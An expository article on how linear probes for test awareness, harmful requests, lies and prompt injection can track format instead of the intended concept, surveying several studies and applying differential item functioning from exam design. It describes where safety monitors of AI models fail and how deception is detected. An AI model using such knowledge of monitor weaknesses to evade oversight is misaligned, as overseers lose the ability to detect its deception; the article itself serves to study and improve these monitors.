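# Detecting probe texts that measure format instead of the intended concept

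## Probes, probe texts and format

A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from the internal state of a neural network. Researchers train probes on language models to find out whether a model is lying, whether a request is harmful, or whether the model can tell that it is being tested. Belinkov (2021) describes the general method in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers leave the model unchanged and train the probe, which is much simpler, to predict a property of a text from the model's internal representation of it. The result depends on the probe, the model, and the data used for each. Belinkov noted that the choice of data had received little study.

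Building a probe requires texts that express a concept and texts that do not. A probe text is one of these texts together with its label, and the target concept is the property that the label names. Format here means a text's source style, length and template. If format correlates with the label, a probe can detect the format instead of the concept and still classify the texts correctly.

### Activations and two kinds of linear probe

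A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called its activation, which is often several thousand numbers long. The layer does this by adding two vectors to the token's activation from the layer below (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *False Sense of Security*). One comes from attention, which draws on the token and those before it, and the other comes from a small network. The last token's activation can therefore carry information about the whole text, and many probes use only that activation. Others average the activations of all the tokens.

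A linear probe turns an activation h into a single score,

s = w·h + b,

where w is a direction in the space of activations and b a constant. Logistic regression chooses both by minimising the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)) over the training texts, with y = +1 for texts that have the concept and −1 for the rest. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, trains its linear probes with this loss. A text far on the correct side of the boundary adds almost nothing to it, and a text far on the wrong side adds a lot.

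The other common method requires no fitting. It sets w to the mean activation of the texts with the concept minus the mean activation of the texts without it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) recommend this method in *The Geometry of Truth* for cases where a second feature's direction is not orthogonal to the truth direction. In those cases, logistic regression tilts away from the second feature, while the difference of means still points along the truth direction. Their argument assumes that the second feature varies independently of truth. If a format appears more often with one label than with the other, that assumption fails and the difference of means includes part of the format.

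### Accuracy and AUROC

Suppose a probe meant to detect when a model is being tested gives three test texts the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three ordinary requests the scores 0.8, −0.5 and −1.2. With a cutoff of zero, the probe classifies five of the six texts correctly, an accuracy of 83 percent. Moving the cutoff to −1 lowers the accuracy to 67 percent, although the scores are the same.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, as *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* explains for medical tests. In the example, the probe ranks eight of the nine such pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.89. In the remaining pair, the positive case scores 0.3 and the negative case scores 0.8. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect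 ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show how far apart two texts are, or why.

### One request in two formats

The same question about baking can be written as a chat message or an exam item. The chat message might read, "hey, my sourdough starter smells like nail polish remover, should i throw it out?" The exam item would be, "Question: A sourdough starter smells like nail polish remover. What should its owner do? (A) Throw it out. (B) Feed it more often. (C) Freeze it. (D) Add salt."

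Suppose the target concept is "being tested", and a request for help with bread is written both as a chat message and in benchmark form. Both versions are labelled "not tested" because the person wanted help. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built such pairs by having a language model rewrite chat requests in benchmark form, for instance as questions with exactly four options, while keeping the original intent and adding no explicit mention of an evaluation. The label is debatable because four lettered options are fair evidence of an exam, though they wouldn't be evidence of a concept such as deception.

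Source style enters the probe texts during collection. A common method takes the "tested" texts from published benchmarks and the "not tested" texts from logs of real conversations, so the two classes differ in vocabulary and tone before a model processes them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined a set of texts used in several studies of test awareness. Words such as "choice" and "would" marked the test class, while "write", "message" and "me" marked the other. The chat message about bread contains a "hey" and a lower-case "i" that are missing from the exam version.

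The template is the fixed wording and layout around the content, such as the word "Question", the letters A to D, and any instruction that introduces the task. It also includes the markers that software inserts where a text or a speaker's turn begins, and mistakes with these are easy to miss. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), processing a chat template's output a second time doubled the start marker for one Mistral model, and the probe then performed at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.534. Noël compared 12 versions of one pipeline that all fit the same published description. The versions differed in choices such as which tokens to drop before averaging and how to encode line breaks, and these choices accounted for 27.5 percent of the variance in the score, more than any other single component.

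The template also affects which token a last-token probe reads. The chat version ends with a question mark after "out" and the exam version with a full stop after "salt", so the probe reads the activation at a different punctuation mark in each. When Marks and Tegmark used the final word of a statement instead of the punctuation after it, the activations sometimes grouped by that word, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, used training pairs with the same multiple-choice question but different answer letters, and balanced the letters A and B across each training set to avoid a bias toward either.

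When a probe averages over a text, each word counts for less in a longer text. The words "nail polish remover" are three of the 14 words in the chat message and three of 29 in the exam version, counting each option letter as a word, so they weigh about half as much in the exam version's average. The options take up much of the rest. When a probe reads one position, extra length moves that position. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), which measures neurons and not a linear probe, added padding before eight kinds of program statement whose readings were sensitive to length. In 54 to 98 percent of prompts, the padding pushed the reading point into a later fifth of the prompt, where a different standard applied. Keeping the original standard cut the measured sensitivity by a median of 26 percent, so some of the apparent effect of length came from the change of standard.

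Length is a stronger cue in some sets of texts than in others. Devbunova's benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for the raw chat prompts. Devbunova removed this gap by sampling chat prompts of matching length. Length alone separates the classes only weakly on the shared test-awareness set, where Nguyen and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.584 and Noël reports 0.595. Noël found a length-only AUROC of 0.799 on a second set, made up of harmful and harmless instructions.

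Finally, Nguyen and colleagues score each text by multiplying each token's activation by the probe direction, averaging the products over the text and comparing the result with a cutoff. (Averaging the activations before multiplying gives the same number.) This calculation doesn't separate what the bread contributed from what the letters A to D contributed, because anything that lies along the direction affects the score.

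### Three faults

Three different faults can produce a probe that does not measure its concept: the whole dataset may confound format with label, a few texts may be faulty, or the probe may memorise. A simple model helps to tell them apart. Suppose each activation is a common base, plus a vector c if the text is a test, plus a vector f if it has the four-option layout, plus noise. Real activations need not add up so neatly. Let p be the share of tests that have the layout and q the share of ordinary requests that have it. The difference of means is then, apart from noise,

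w = c + (p − q)f,

and rewriting the bread request as an exam item changes its score by

w·f = c·f + (p − q)f·f.

The score can move because the classes have different shares of the layout or because c and f overlap in the model's activations. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) found both causes for properties other than format. Correlated training texts caused most of the unwanted sensitivity. But when the target was sentiment about the service in restaurant reviews, some sensitivity to sentiment about the food remained after Klein balanced the training texts. The service and food directions overlapped, with cosines of 0.65 to 0.83.

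If every test has four options and every request is a chat message, then p = 1, q = 0 and the direction is c + f. The concept and the format are then completely confounded, and no calculation on those texts can separate c from f. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case. All the false answers came from a model instructed to play a persona such as a flat-earther, and all the true answers came from the default assistant, so the instruction alone predicted the truth label perfectly. The researchers had to place the true answers under the persona instructions as well before they could test whether a probe followed truth. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) gives a similar warning about one of its own test settings, in which the deception label coincides almost exactly with the condition that generated the text.

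Suppose 200 tests and 200 requests are all chat messages, except for ten requests that an editor has put into four-option form. Here p = 0 and q = 0.05, so the direction is c − 0.05f, which is close to c. The probe works well overall but mismeasures those ten texts. If c and f each have length 1 and their overlap c·f is 0.3, the exam version of the bread request still scores 0.25 higher than the chat version, which is about a quarter of the gap that the concept itself produces.

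Those ten texts can also distort the probe during training. The difference of means gives every text in a class equal weight, so the ten contribute a twentieth of their class average. Logistic regression gives more weight to texts with larger errors. A text's effect on w is proportional to 1/(1 + e^(ys)), which is near zero for a text that the probe classifies correctly with confidence and near one for a bad mistake. If the odd layout puts the ten texts on the wrong side of the boundary, they affect w more than their number suggests.

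A probe can memorise its training labels even when every text is sound. When activations have more dimensions than there are training texts, such as 4,000 dimensions and 400 texts, a linear classifier can generally fit any labels, including random ones. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, describe a version in which the probe stores a label for each word. Control tasks, which repeat the training and scoring with random labels, measure how much of a probe's score could come from memorisation.

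Detecting probe texts that measure format is mainly a matter of finding a few faulty texts, but a confounded dataset makes this hard. To identify the exam version of the bread request as faulty, an analyst has to compare it with texts that match it on the target concept but have a different layout. If format and concept are completely confounded, the dataset has no such texts. Every four-option text has the same shift as the others in its class, so the analyst can't pick out the faulty ones.

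### Why a high held-out score can hide the fault

Researchers usually test a probe on texts held out from training. This catches memorisation if the held-out texts are new. *PRISM* (2026) audited the released data and code of a published test-awareness probe and found that 194 of the 685 positive test texts also appeared word for word in the training set. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) guards against such leaks by holding out entire base problems, so the training and test sets share no templates or near-copies.

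Removing duplicates does not remove a format that appears throughout the collection. In the *PRISM* audit, a classifier that only counted words still reached 96.0 percent accuracy on a split with no duplicates and no pairs divided between training and test. The probe's developers had reported 95.1 percent for the probe on their own split, without that cleaning. A random split puts texts from the same sources and templates in both training and test sets, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test.

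Klein proves in two lines that the problem extends further. Let T be 1 for a test and 0 otherwise, and let N be 1 for the four-option layout and 0 otherwise. The table compares a score that depends only on the concept, one that also depends partly on layout, and one that depends only on layout.

| Text | Concept alone (T) | Mixture (T + 0.25N) | Layout alone (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, four options | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
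| Test, chat message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bread request, four options | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Bread request, chat message | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mixture scores both tests above both requests, so its AUROC is 1, the same as the pure score's. This is true for any weight on N between 0 and 1, however the formats are distributed. AUROC would not reveal the fault even on a held-out set with all four kinds of text, because it compares only texts with different labels. The fault appears only in comparisons between texts that share a label and differ in layout, such as the two tests or the two bread requests.

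The layout score fails on the full table, with an AUROC of 0.5. But it too reaches 1 if the held-out set contains only the top and bottom rows, and it reaches 0.9 if layout agrees with the label in 90 percent of each class.

Probes often score high on texts from the same distribution as their training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), deception probes tested this way reached an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of ten datasets. Noël also obtained 0.993 on the shared test-awareness set, using word counts alone. A good probe would score this high, but a probe that mixes the concept with format could too.

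The question is whether an analyst can pick out the faulty texts in a set with a good overall score. Exam designers face a similar problem with unfair questions. They look for differential item functioning (DIF), which *Analyzing Process Data from Computer-Based Assessments* (2026) defines as unequal chances of a correct answer for people from different groups who match on ability. Machine learning offers two alternative kinds of method. Control tasks measure how well a probe can do when its labels are meaningless. Tests for dataset artifacts, which are surface features that predict a label without being what the label means, often use only the texts, as the word-counting classifiers do. DIF has the advantage of judging items one at a time, but someone has to decide which texts match on the target concept, and the most readily available measure of that is the probe that is itself in doubt.

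## Evidence that probes can follow format

Researchers often check a probe for format by comparing it with a cruder classifier. Nguyen and colleagues did this for a test-awareness probe on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.598 for a count of special characters and slightly less for prompt length, and they concluded that it had learned meaningful features of evaluation. The comparison rules out a probe that relies only on length or only on punctuation, but not one that relies on a mixture of cues, or on a cue such as a multiple-choice layout that neither count captures well. A stronger test changes a text's format while keeping the concept, or the reverse, and checks whether the probe's score changes. Researchers have run such tests on probes for test awareness, harmful requests and lies.

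### Test awareness

Devbunova built four groups of texts for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model from the same family. Two groups are evaluations and two are ordinary requests for help, which Devbunova calls deployment. One group of each kind is in benchmark format and the other is in casual format. The benchmark-format evaluations come from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three published sets of exam-style questions. The casual evaluations are the first lines of the dialogues in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations. The casual requests are opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and the benchmark-format requests are rewritten versions of some of them.

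The standard probe is a logistic regression on the last token's activation. Devbunova trained it on benchmark evaluations and casual requests, the two groups researchers usually have, with 1,076 texts in each. She trained a second probe, the crossed probe, on all four groups. The table shows the share of each group that the probes classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Purpose and format | Source | Standard probe | Crossed probe |
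|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, casual | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, casual | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe sorted the texts by format and got almost every text wrong in the two groups it had not seen. The 94.5 percent figure hardly varied across layers. When a language model rewrote the casual requests in formal, academic prose but kept their layout, the probe classified almost none of them as evaluation, so tone was not the cause. Small details of the template mattered, however. In early versions of the requests rewritten into the template, the rewriting model sometimes filled in an answer, and the probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of them as evaluation. The figure rose to about 94 percent once Devbunova removed the answers.

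The additive model, with c for purpose and f for format, can explain both errors. Purpose and format always vary together in the standard probe's training texts, so its direction is w = c + f. With a cutoff halfway between the groups, the probe classifies a request in benchmark format as a test if w·f is greater than w·c, which is true whenever f is longer than c. Under the same condition, it classifies a casual evaluation as not a test. The probe would therefore make both errors if format changed the activations more than purpose did.

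The casual evaluations are weaker evidence than the rewritten requests. The first line of a dialogue contains no task, so its label depends entirely on the dataset it came from, and a probe that reads it as ordinary conversation has arguably made no mistake. With the rewritten requests, however, the model itself may take the text for a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gave Devbunova's texts to a range of open models and asked them directly which were evaluations. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B, the model that Devbunova probed, scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts and 0.491 on the crossed texts. It recognised over 90 percent of the evaluations in benchmark format but mistook nearly all the requests in that format for evaluations. A probe that classifies those requests as tests may therefore accurately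 predict what the model would answer. This is a fault only if the probe is supposed to detect actual tests rather than texts the model takes for tests.

Devbunova presents the crossed probe as a success, since it gets 92.8 percent of the rewritten requests right. But every deployment text in the design comes from ShareGPT, including the rewritten ones, and every evaluation text comes from somewhere else. Let g be whatever ShareGPT messages have in common in the activations, such as their topics. The difference of means is then

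w = c + (p − q)f − g,

where p and q are again the shares of tests and requests that have the benchmark layout. Crossing the formats makes p and q similar and removes most of f. It leaves g in place, and a probe that only recognised ShareGPT material could produce the whole right-hand column of the table. The held-out texts can't reveal this because they are a fifth of the same pool. Unless the split kept each message together with its rewritten version, the probe had also seen some of the test requests in their other format.

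The closest thing to a test on new sources used 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to evaluate models. Both probes classified all 920 as deployment. Devbunova concludes from this that such probes should not be used as general safety monitors. The result is also evidence against the idea that the crossed probe learned to recognise evaluations in general, although a harmful request alone may not show that it is part of a test.

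Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on a different set of evaluation and deployment prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, while one model's own accuracy fell from 57.5 to 33.8 percent on the rewritten prompts. They conclude that the model represents the distinction between evaluation and deployment independently of format. However, they used the collection that Noël could classify almost perfectly by counting words, and a rewritten prompt can keep much of its vocabulary. They do not report training or testing a probe on the crossed texts, where format does not indicate purpose.

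Researchers can avoid the difference in source by writing the texts in pairs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and match in style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair presents the task as a user's request and the other as part of an evaluation, for example by mentioning a benchmark. This pairing removes g and most of f. The prompts still differ in the wording that identifies the task as a test, so the probe could still depend on a word such as "benchmark".

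### Harmful requests

Wang and colleagues examined probes that separate malicious requests from ordinary ones in seven models. They trained each probe on one malicious set and one harmless set, and it was more than 98 percent accurate on held-out texts from the same two sets. They then trained naive Bayes classifiers on n-grams, which are sequences of one to three words. These classifiers were between 84 and 100 percent accurate, mostly above 95. Word counts are therefore enough to separate the sets, though this doesn't show that the probes rely on them.

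Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping the phrasing, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts still classified 63 to 92 percent of the harmless versions as malicious. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions from two of the four sets, the probes classified 83 to 100 percent of them correctly. In a separate test, the probes wrongly flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The probes therefore appear to depend on both phrasing and vocabulary.

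One weakness of the experiment is that the instructions for replacing harmful content asked for words that looked or sounded like the originals, such as "book" for "bomb" and "lauder clothes" for "launder money". Some of the harmless versions may therefore be odd texts that closely resemble malicious ones. Wang and colleagues also paraphrased only the harmless versions. A probe that classified any paraphrased prompt as harmless would have scored just as well, and testing on paraphrased malicious prompts would have exposed it. There is some reason to suspect that the probes did this, because they caught at most 43 percent of AdvBench and 31 percent of HarmBench when those malicious sets were absent from training.

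A larger doubt comes from the training data, which took malicious prompts from collections of attacks and harmless ones from general instructions. The data therefore included no harmless requests phrased like attacks. Phrasing and harm were almost completely confounded, so a probe could use either one to separate the two classes. The results show that probes trained on such data go wrong, but not that probes trained on better examples would.

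A later study of a related problem suggests that better training examples can greatly reduce false alarms. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) trained probes to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads, such as an email or web page. In the usual training data, the harmless examples come from other points in the same conversations and never have an attack's formatting. Kale and Vishwanath added two kinds of matched example. A clean twin is the same point in the same task without the injection, and a look-alike puts a harmless notice inside the attack's formatting. They tested six models in simulated applications such as banking and email, using the same classifier with and without the new examples. In applications seen in training, false alarms on look-alikes fell from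 92–98 percent to 3–16 percent. On conversations without an injection, they fell from 41–80 percent to 4–27 percent. With a stricter cutoff, the median probe caught 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, up from 91 percent.

The matched examples mainly reduced false alarms from the cue they were matched on. Look-alikes alone cut the median false-alarm rate on other look-alikes from 96 to 12 percent, but the rate on clean twins was still 37 percent. Clean twins alone cut the rate on clean twins from 57 to 22 percent but left the rate on look-alikes at 89 percent. The improvement carried over only partly to formatting the look-alikes had not covered. When Kale and Vishwanath put the harmless notices into two other attack templates, the probes still flagged 49 percent of them. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the probes flagged only 58 percent of attacks written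 as plain text, down from 89 percent without the matched examples.

A text-only classifier also improved. Its false-alarm rate on look-alikes in the familiar applications fell from 81 to 4 percent, so much of the original fault lay in the training data rather than the activations. Each simulated application reuses a single attacker account, and the account details alone could identify some attacks, so the gain doesn't prove that the probes detect malicious intent.

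Wang and colleagues' conclusion is therefore too broad if it means that probes can only learn superficial patterns. But false alarms on harmless texts also occur elsewhere. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmful requests clearly beat word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, the probes lost much of this advantage and flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

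David and Fomin (2026) reply more directly to Wang and colleagues in *Prompted to Discriminate*. They used 13 collections of prompts, nine of them with malicious examples. For each test they left one collection out of training, then measured how well the probe ranked that collection's malicious prompts above a fixed pool of harmless ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 across the nine collections. It was 0.98 on AdvBench, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes for the same model had caught only 15 or 42 percent of that collection, depending on the malicious set used in training. David and Fomin trained their probe on a wider range of texts, and AUROC can stay high even when a cutoff chosen on one collection fails on another. With a cutoff that allowed 1 percent false alarms, their probe caught 78 percent of AdvBench but only 24 percent of HarmBench and 6 percent of a prompt-injection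 set.

David and Fomin mainly tested whether adding an instruction after the request would help. When the instruction asked the model to classify the input as malicious or benign, the average AUROC rose by 3.8 points on Llama, 3.2 on Gemma and 0.6 on Qwen. Asking it to choose between the meaningless labels A and B gave similar gains of 3.6, 2.7 and 1.2 points. David and Fomin argue that trigger words can't explain the gain, since A and B contain none. That is true of the added instruction, but the requests still contain their own trigger words, which a probe could use with or without the instruction. They explicitly don't claim that their probe measures harmfulness, and they didn't test harmless prompts phrased like attacks. Their reply shows that probes can rank unfamiliar malicious prompts fairly well, but it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' main finding about phrasing.

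David and Fomin describe an earlier study by Fomin in which classifiers lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC on new datasets, but shortcuts tied to particular datasets did not cause the loss. A drop on new data is therefore weak evidence that a probe follows format. Tests that change a single property of a text, as Wang and colleagues' replacements were meant to do, give better evidence.

### Lies

Von Klinski and colleagues tested lie probes on 8,916 answers from three models, half of them true and half false. They paired the default assistant's true answers with the persona prompts, so that the system prompt (the instruction that sets up the conversation) no longer indicated whether an answer was true or false. In one example, the prompt introduces a conspiracy theorist and the question is whether the Moon landing took place on a film set. The true answer is that the landing was real, and the false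 answer is that the government faked it.

They tested eight earlier probes, one of them in both a plain and a chat version, and a new probe of their own. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B and describes each probe by its training texts. In the column headed "shared assistant prompt", both answers follow the default assistant's prompt instead of the persona's. The compliance test is a separate set of questions in which the true answer breaks an instruction.

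| Training texts | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Shared assistant prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.991 | 0.141 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.819 | 0.170 |
| Facts after honest or untruthful instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.602 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.893 | 0.393 |
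| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.986 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, chat version | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.976 | 0.105 |
| True and false statements, plain version | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.766 | 0.070 |
| One pair: "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.881 | 0.046 |
| One pair: "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.090 | 0.956 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.978 | 1.000 |

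Under the persona prompts, the AUROC of the "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.901 to 0.328, and that of the probe trained on honest or dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438. Both values are below chance (0.5), so the probes were ranking lies above true answers. Losing a cue from the system prompt could only have lowered them to chance, so both probes must be following something that reversed.

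Moving the true answers also reverses at least two other cues, likelihood and compliance. Under the original prompts, the model gave the true answer the higher probability in 83 percent of pairs, and both answers followed their instructions. Under the persona prompt, the true answer is less likely and disobeys the instruction to play the persona. The large falls therefore reflect both these reversals and the loss of the prompt as a cue.

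The assistant prompt helps separate these effects because it is also the same for both answers but leaves the true answer more likely and more compliant. Under this prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe rose to 0.991 and the honest-or-dishonest probe reached 0.819, close to its original score. Most of their poor performance under the persona prompt must therefore have come from the reversed cues, not from the loss of the prompt as a cue. The probe trained on honest or untruthful instructions is the most likely to depend on the prompt, since it fell from 0.921 to 0.602 even though the other cues still favoured the truth. Its training texts were the same facts after two opposite instructions, so only the instruction separated the classes.

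Von Klinski and colleagues also tested the other cues directly. In the compliance test, the system prompt requires an integer in square brackets, the question is 7 + 6, and the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]". Other questions require round brackets, so the shape of the bracket doesn't give the answer away. Eight of the nine earlier probe versions scored below 0.4, meaning they ranked the wrong but compliant answer higher. The exception had already ranked lies above true answers on the original data, so its high score here doesn't show that it is reliable. Another test made the false answer more likely, and a further one gave the persona a private false belief that it was free to contradict. Several earlier probes passed one or both.

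Two of the earlier probes still performed well under the persona prompts on Llama. One was trained on true and false answers to the same prompt and the other on true and false statements in chat form, so the instructions in their training texts could not reveal the label. The first also performed well on two Gemma models, scoring 0.934 and 0.955, but the second fell from 0.672 to 0.215 on Gemma 4. Known cues don't explain every failure. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three extra tests, yet it dropped from 1.000 to 0.171 under the persona prompts.

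The new probe reached 0.976 on Llama and at least 0.900 on the other models. It was trained on simple facts and on questions where the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so that obeying the prompt conflicts with telling the truth. This design partly explains the probe's perfect or nearly perfect scores on the extra tests, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The persona results are a fairer test because the training texts contained no such personas.

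Some of the improvement came from changing which token the probe reads, rather than from the texts. The plain version of the true-and-false-statements probe reads the last token of the statement. When von Klinski and colleagues had it read the end-of-turn marker instead, its AUROC on the original data rose from 0.628 to 0.900. A probe can therefore do badly because of where it reads, even when its texts are sound.

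### Length

Length is the easiest part of format to equalise, and some probes barely change when researchers equalise it. The two training groups for Devbunova's standard probe had matching lengths, so a length difference between them can't explain the probe's errors on the rewritten requests.

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) added filler to honest prompts until they were as long as the prompts that told a model to lie. The main measure, which is not a probe, arranges a text's activations in a matrix and calculates the share of the total that lies outside the eight largest singular values. This share is higher when the activations are harder to summarise in a few directions. On 20 facts about geography, the lie scored higher than the honest answer every time, with or without filler. On average, lies scored 1.49 times as high as honest answers without filler and 1.33 times as high with it. Length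 therefore contributed to the gap, but the measure still separated lies from honest answers perfectly.

Nyoma repeated the check with an actual probe, trained on English lies and tested in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. Padding raised the average length of the honest prompts from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens, and the AUROC remained 1.000 in all four languages. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the honest prompts received filler, so the filler itself predicted the label perfectly, and every lie followed the same kind of role-play instruction. A probe could have used either cue. Padding also reduced transfer between models. A probe trained on Qwen had an AUROC of 0.96 on Phi-3 before the padding and close to zero after it. Nyoma attributes this to Phi-3's unusual sensitivity to the filler but leaves the question open.

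A bluffing game provided a second way to produce lies. Probes trained on one kind of lie and tested on the other averaged 0.873 within the same model and 0.821 across models, which is a better sign that these probes don't depend on a single template.

Length does matter in some datasets. For the prompt-injection data, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers describing only the position in the conversation and the lengths of its parts. Without using the model, it reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in familiar applications. The position numbers alone reached 0.80 to 0.86, and adding the lengths raised the AUROC because an injection makes the text longer.

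Matching by length can also discard most of a dataset. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares reasoning problems with factual questions, and the problems were so much longer that length alone predicted the label very strongly. Pairing each problem with a question of nearly equal length left only 20 usable examples, too few to train a reliable probe on thousands of dimensions. The long reasoning problems, which such matching removes most often, may also be the most typical ones.

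### Individual texts

These results are all rates or averages over groups of texts. Devbunova reports that the crossed probe misclassified 7.2 percent of the rewritten requests but doesn't identify them. They could be requests that the rewriting turned into genuine exam questions, or ordinary requests that resemble MMLU. Wang and colleagues likewise give the share of harmless versions that each probe flagged without identifying the prompts.

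Von Klinski and colleagues report separate results for each of the 15 personas. Under the persona prompts on Llama, their new probe had an AUROC of 1.000 for the conspiracy theorist but 0.892 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. They suggest that the model's knowledge of such a well-described fictional world is entangled with its knowledge of the real one. One of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal. If that question is faulty, the cause is more likely its content than its format. An average over about 100 questions can't show whether that one is faulty.

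Nguyen and colleagues examined the texts with the 20 highest and 20 lowest activations across their datasets and noticed that prompts classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. The probe also sometimes scored maths questions from real users as tests. But an extreme score can come from a strong instance of the concept as well as from an unusual format, so the most extreme texts aren't necessarily the faulty ones.

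In paired designs, each rewritten request has an original and each injection has a clean version, so an analyst can calculate how much the score changes within each pair. If a change of layout raises the scores of 200 requests by 0.25 on average, it may have raised every score by 0.25, or it may have raised ten of them by 5 and left the other 190 unchanged. The remedy in the first case is to rebalance the formats across the whole training set, and in the second it is to inspect the ten texts.

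## What differential item functioning means

Exam designers, like probe builders, often start from a gap between two group averages. Suppose 80 percent of the students at one school answer a question correctly and only 50 percent at another. The question may be unfair, perhaps because it describes a sport that only the first school plays. Or the first school's students may know the subject better, in which case a fair question would produce a gap too. The two percentages alone can't show which explanation is right. *DIF Detection and Description* (Dorans and Holland, 1992) stresses the need to compare the comparable, which here means students who are equally good at the subject.

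### Impact and DIF

Suppose two schools each enter 100 students. The first school has 80 strong students and 20 weak ones, and is the reference group. The second has 20 strong students and 80 weak ones, and is the focal group, which is usually the group that analysts think a question may disadvantage. The table gives the percentage who answer each of three questions correctly.

| Question | Strong, reference | Strong, focal | Weak, reference | Weak, focal | All, reference | All, focal |
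|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 80 | 30 |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | 40 | 75 | 80 | 80 |

Question 1 has no DIF. Students of the same strength do equally well at both schools, so the whole 30-point gap exists because the focal school has more weak students. Specialists in educational measurement call such a difference in the trait "impact." Question 2 has the same impact but also has DIF, because focal students do 20 points worse than reference students of the same strength. This widens the gap to 50 points.

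On question 3, weak focal students do 35 points better than weak reference students, and strong focal students do 10 points better than strong reference students. This DIF in favour of the focal group offsets the impact, so the question has no overall gap, and a designer who looked only at the totals would pass it.

### The formal definition

A question has no DIF if

P(Y | trait, group) = P(Y | trait)

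for every level of the trait and every group. Y is the response, such as a right or wrong answer. The trait, often written θ, is the property that the designer wants to measure, and the group here is the school. P stands for the probability of each possible response, given whatever follows the vertical bar. If the equation holds, someone who already knows a student's ability can't predict the answer any better by learning which school the student attends.

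In *A Selective Intellectual History of Differential Item Functioning Analysis*, Thissen traces this condition to Mellenbergh, who used it in 1989 to define the absence of item bias (an earlier name for DIF). Meredith extended it in 1993 to any set of observed variables and called it measurement invariance. Both terms concern the same condition, but DIF analysts check it one question at a time.

Y can also be a number, such as a probe's score. P then covers the whole distribution of scores, so equal averages are not enough to rule out differential item functioning. Suppose ordinary requests score −1 on average both as chat messages and as exam items, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the chat messages and 1 for the exam items. If the scores are normally distributed, a probe with a cutoff of zero wrongly classifies about 2 percent of the chat messages and 16 percent of the exam items as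 tests.

### Uniform and nonuniform DIF

DIF is uniform if it shifts the responses by the same amount at every level of the trait, and nonuniform if the shift depends on the level. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, express this with a standard model of the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer. In the reference group, the log odds are aθ + d, where θ is the trait level, a reflects how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones, and d reflects how easy it is. In the focal group, the log odds also include a shift of δ + γθ.

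When γ is zero and δ is not, the DIF is uniform. On a graph of the chance of a correct answer against ability, both groups have the same S-shaped curve, but the focal group's curve is shifted to one side. Suppose a = 1, d = 0 and δ = −1. At an ability of 0, 50 percent of reference students and 27 percent of focal students answer correctly. At an ability of 3, 95 percent and 88 percent do. The difference in log odds is the same at every ability, but the gap in percentage points shrinks from 23 to 7.

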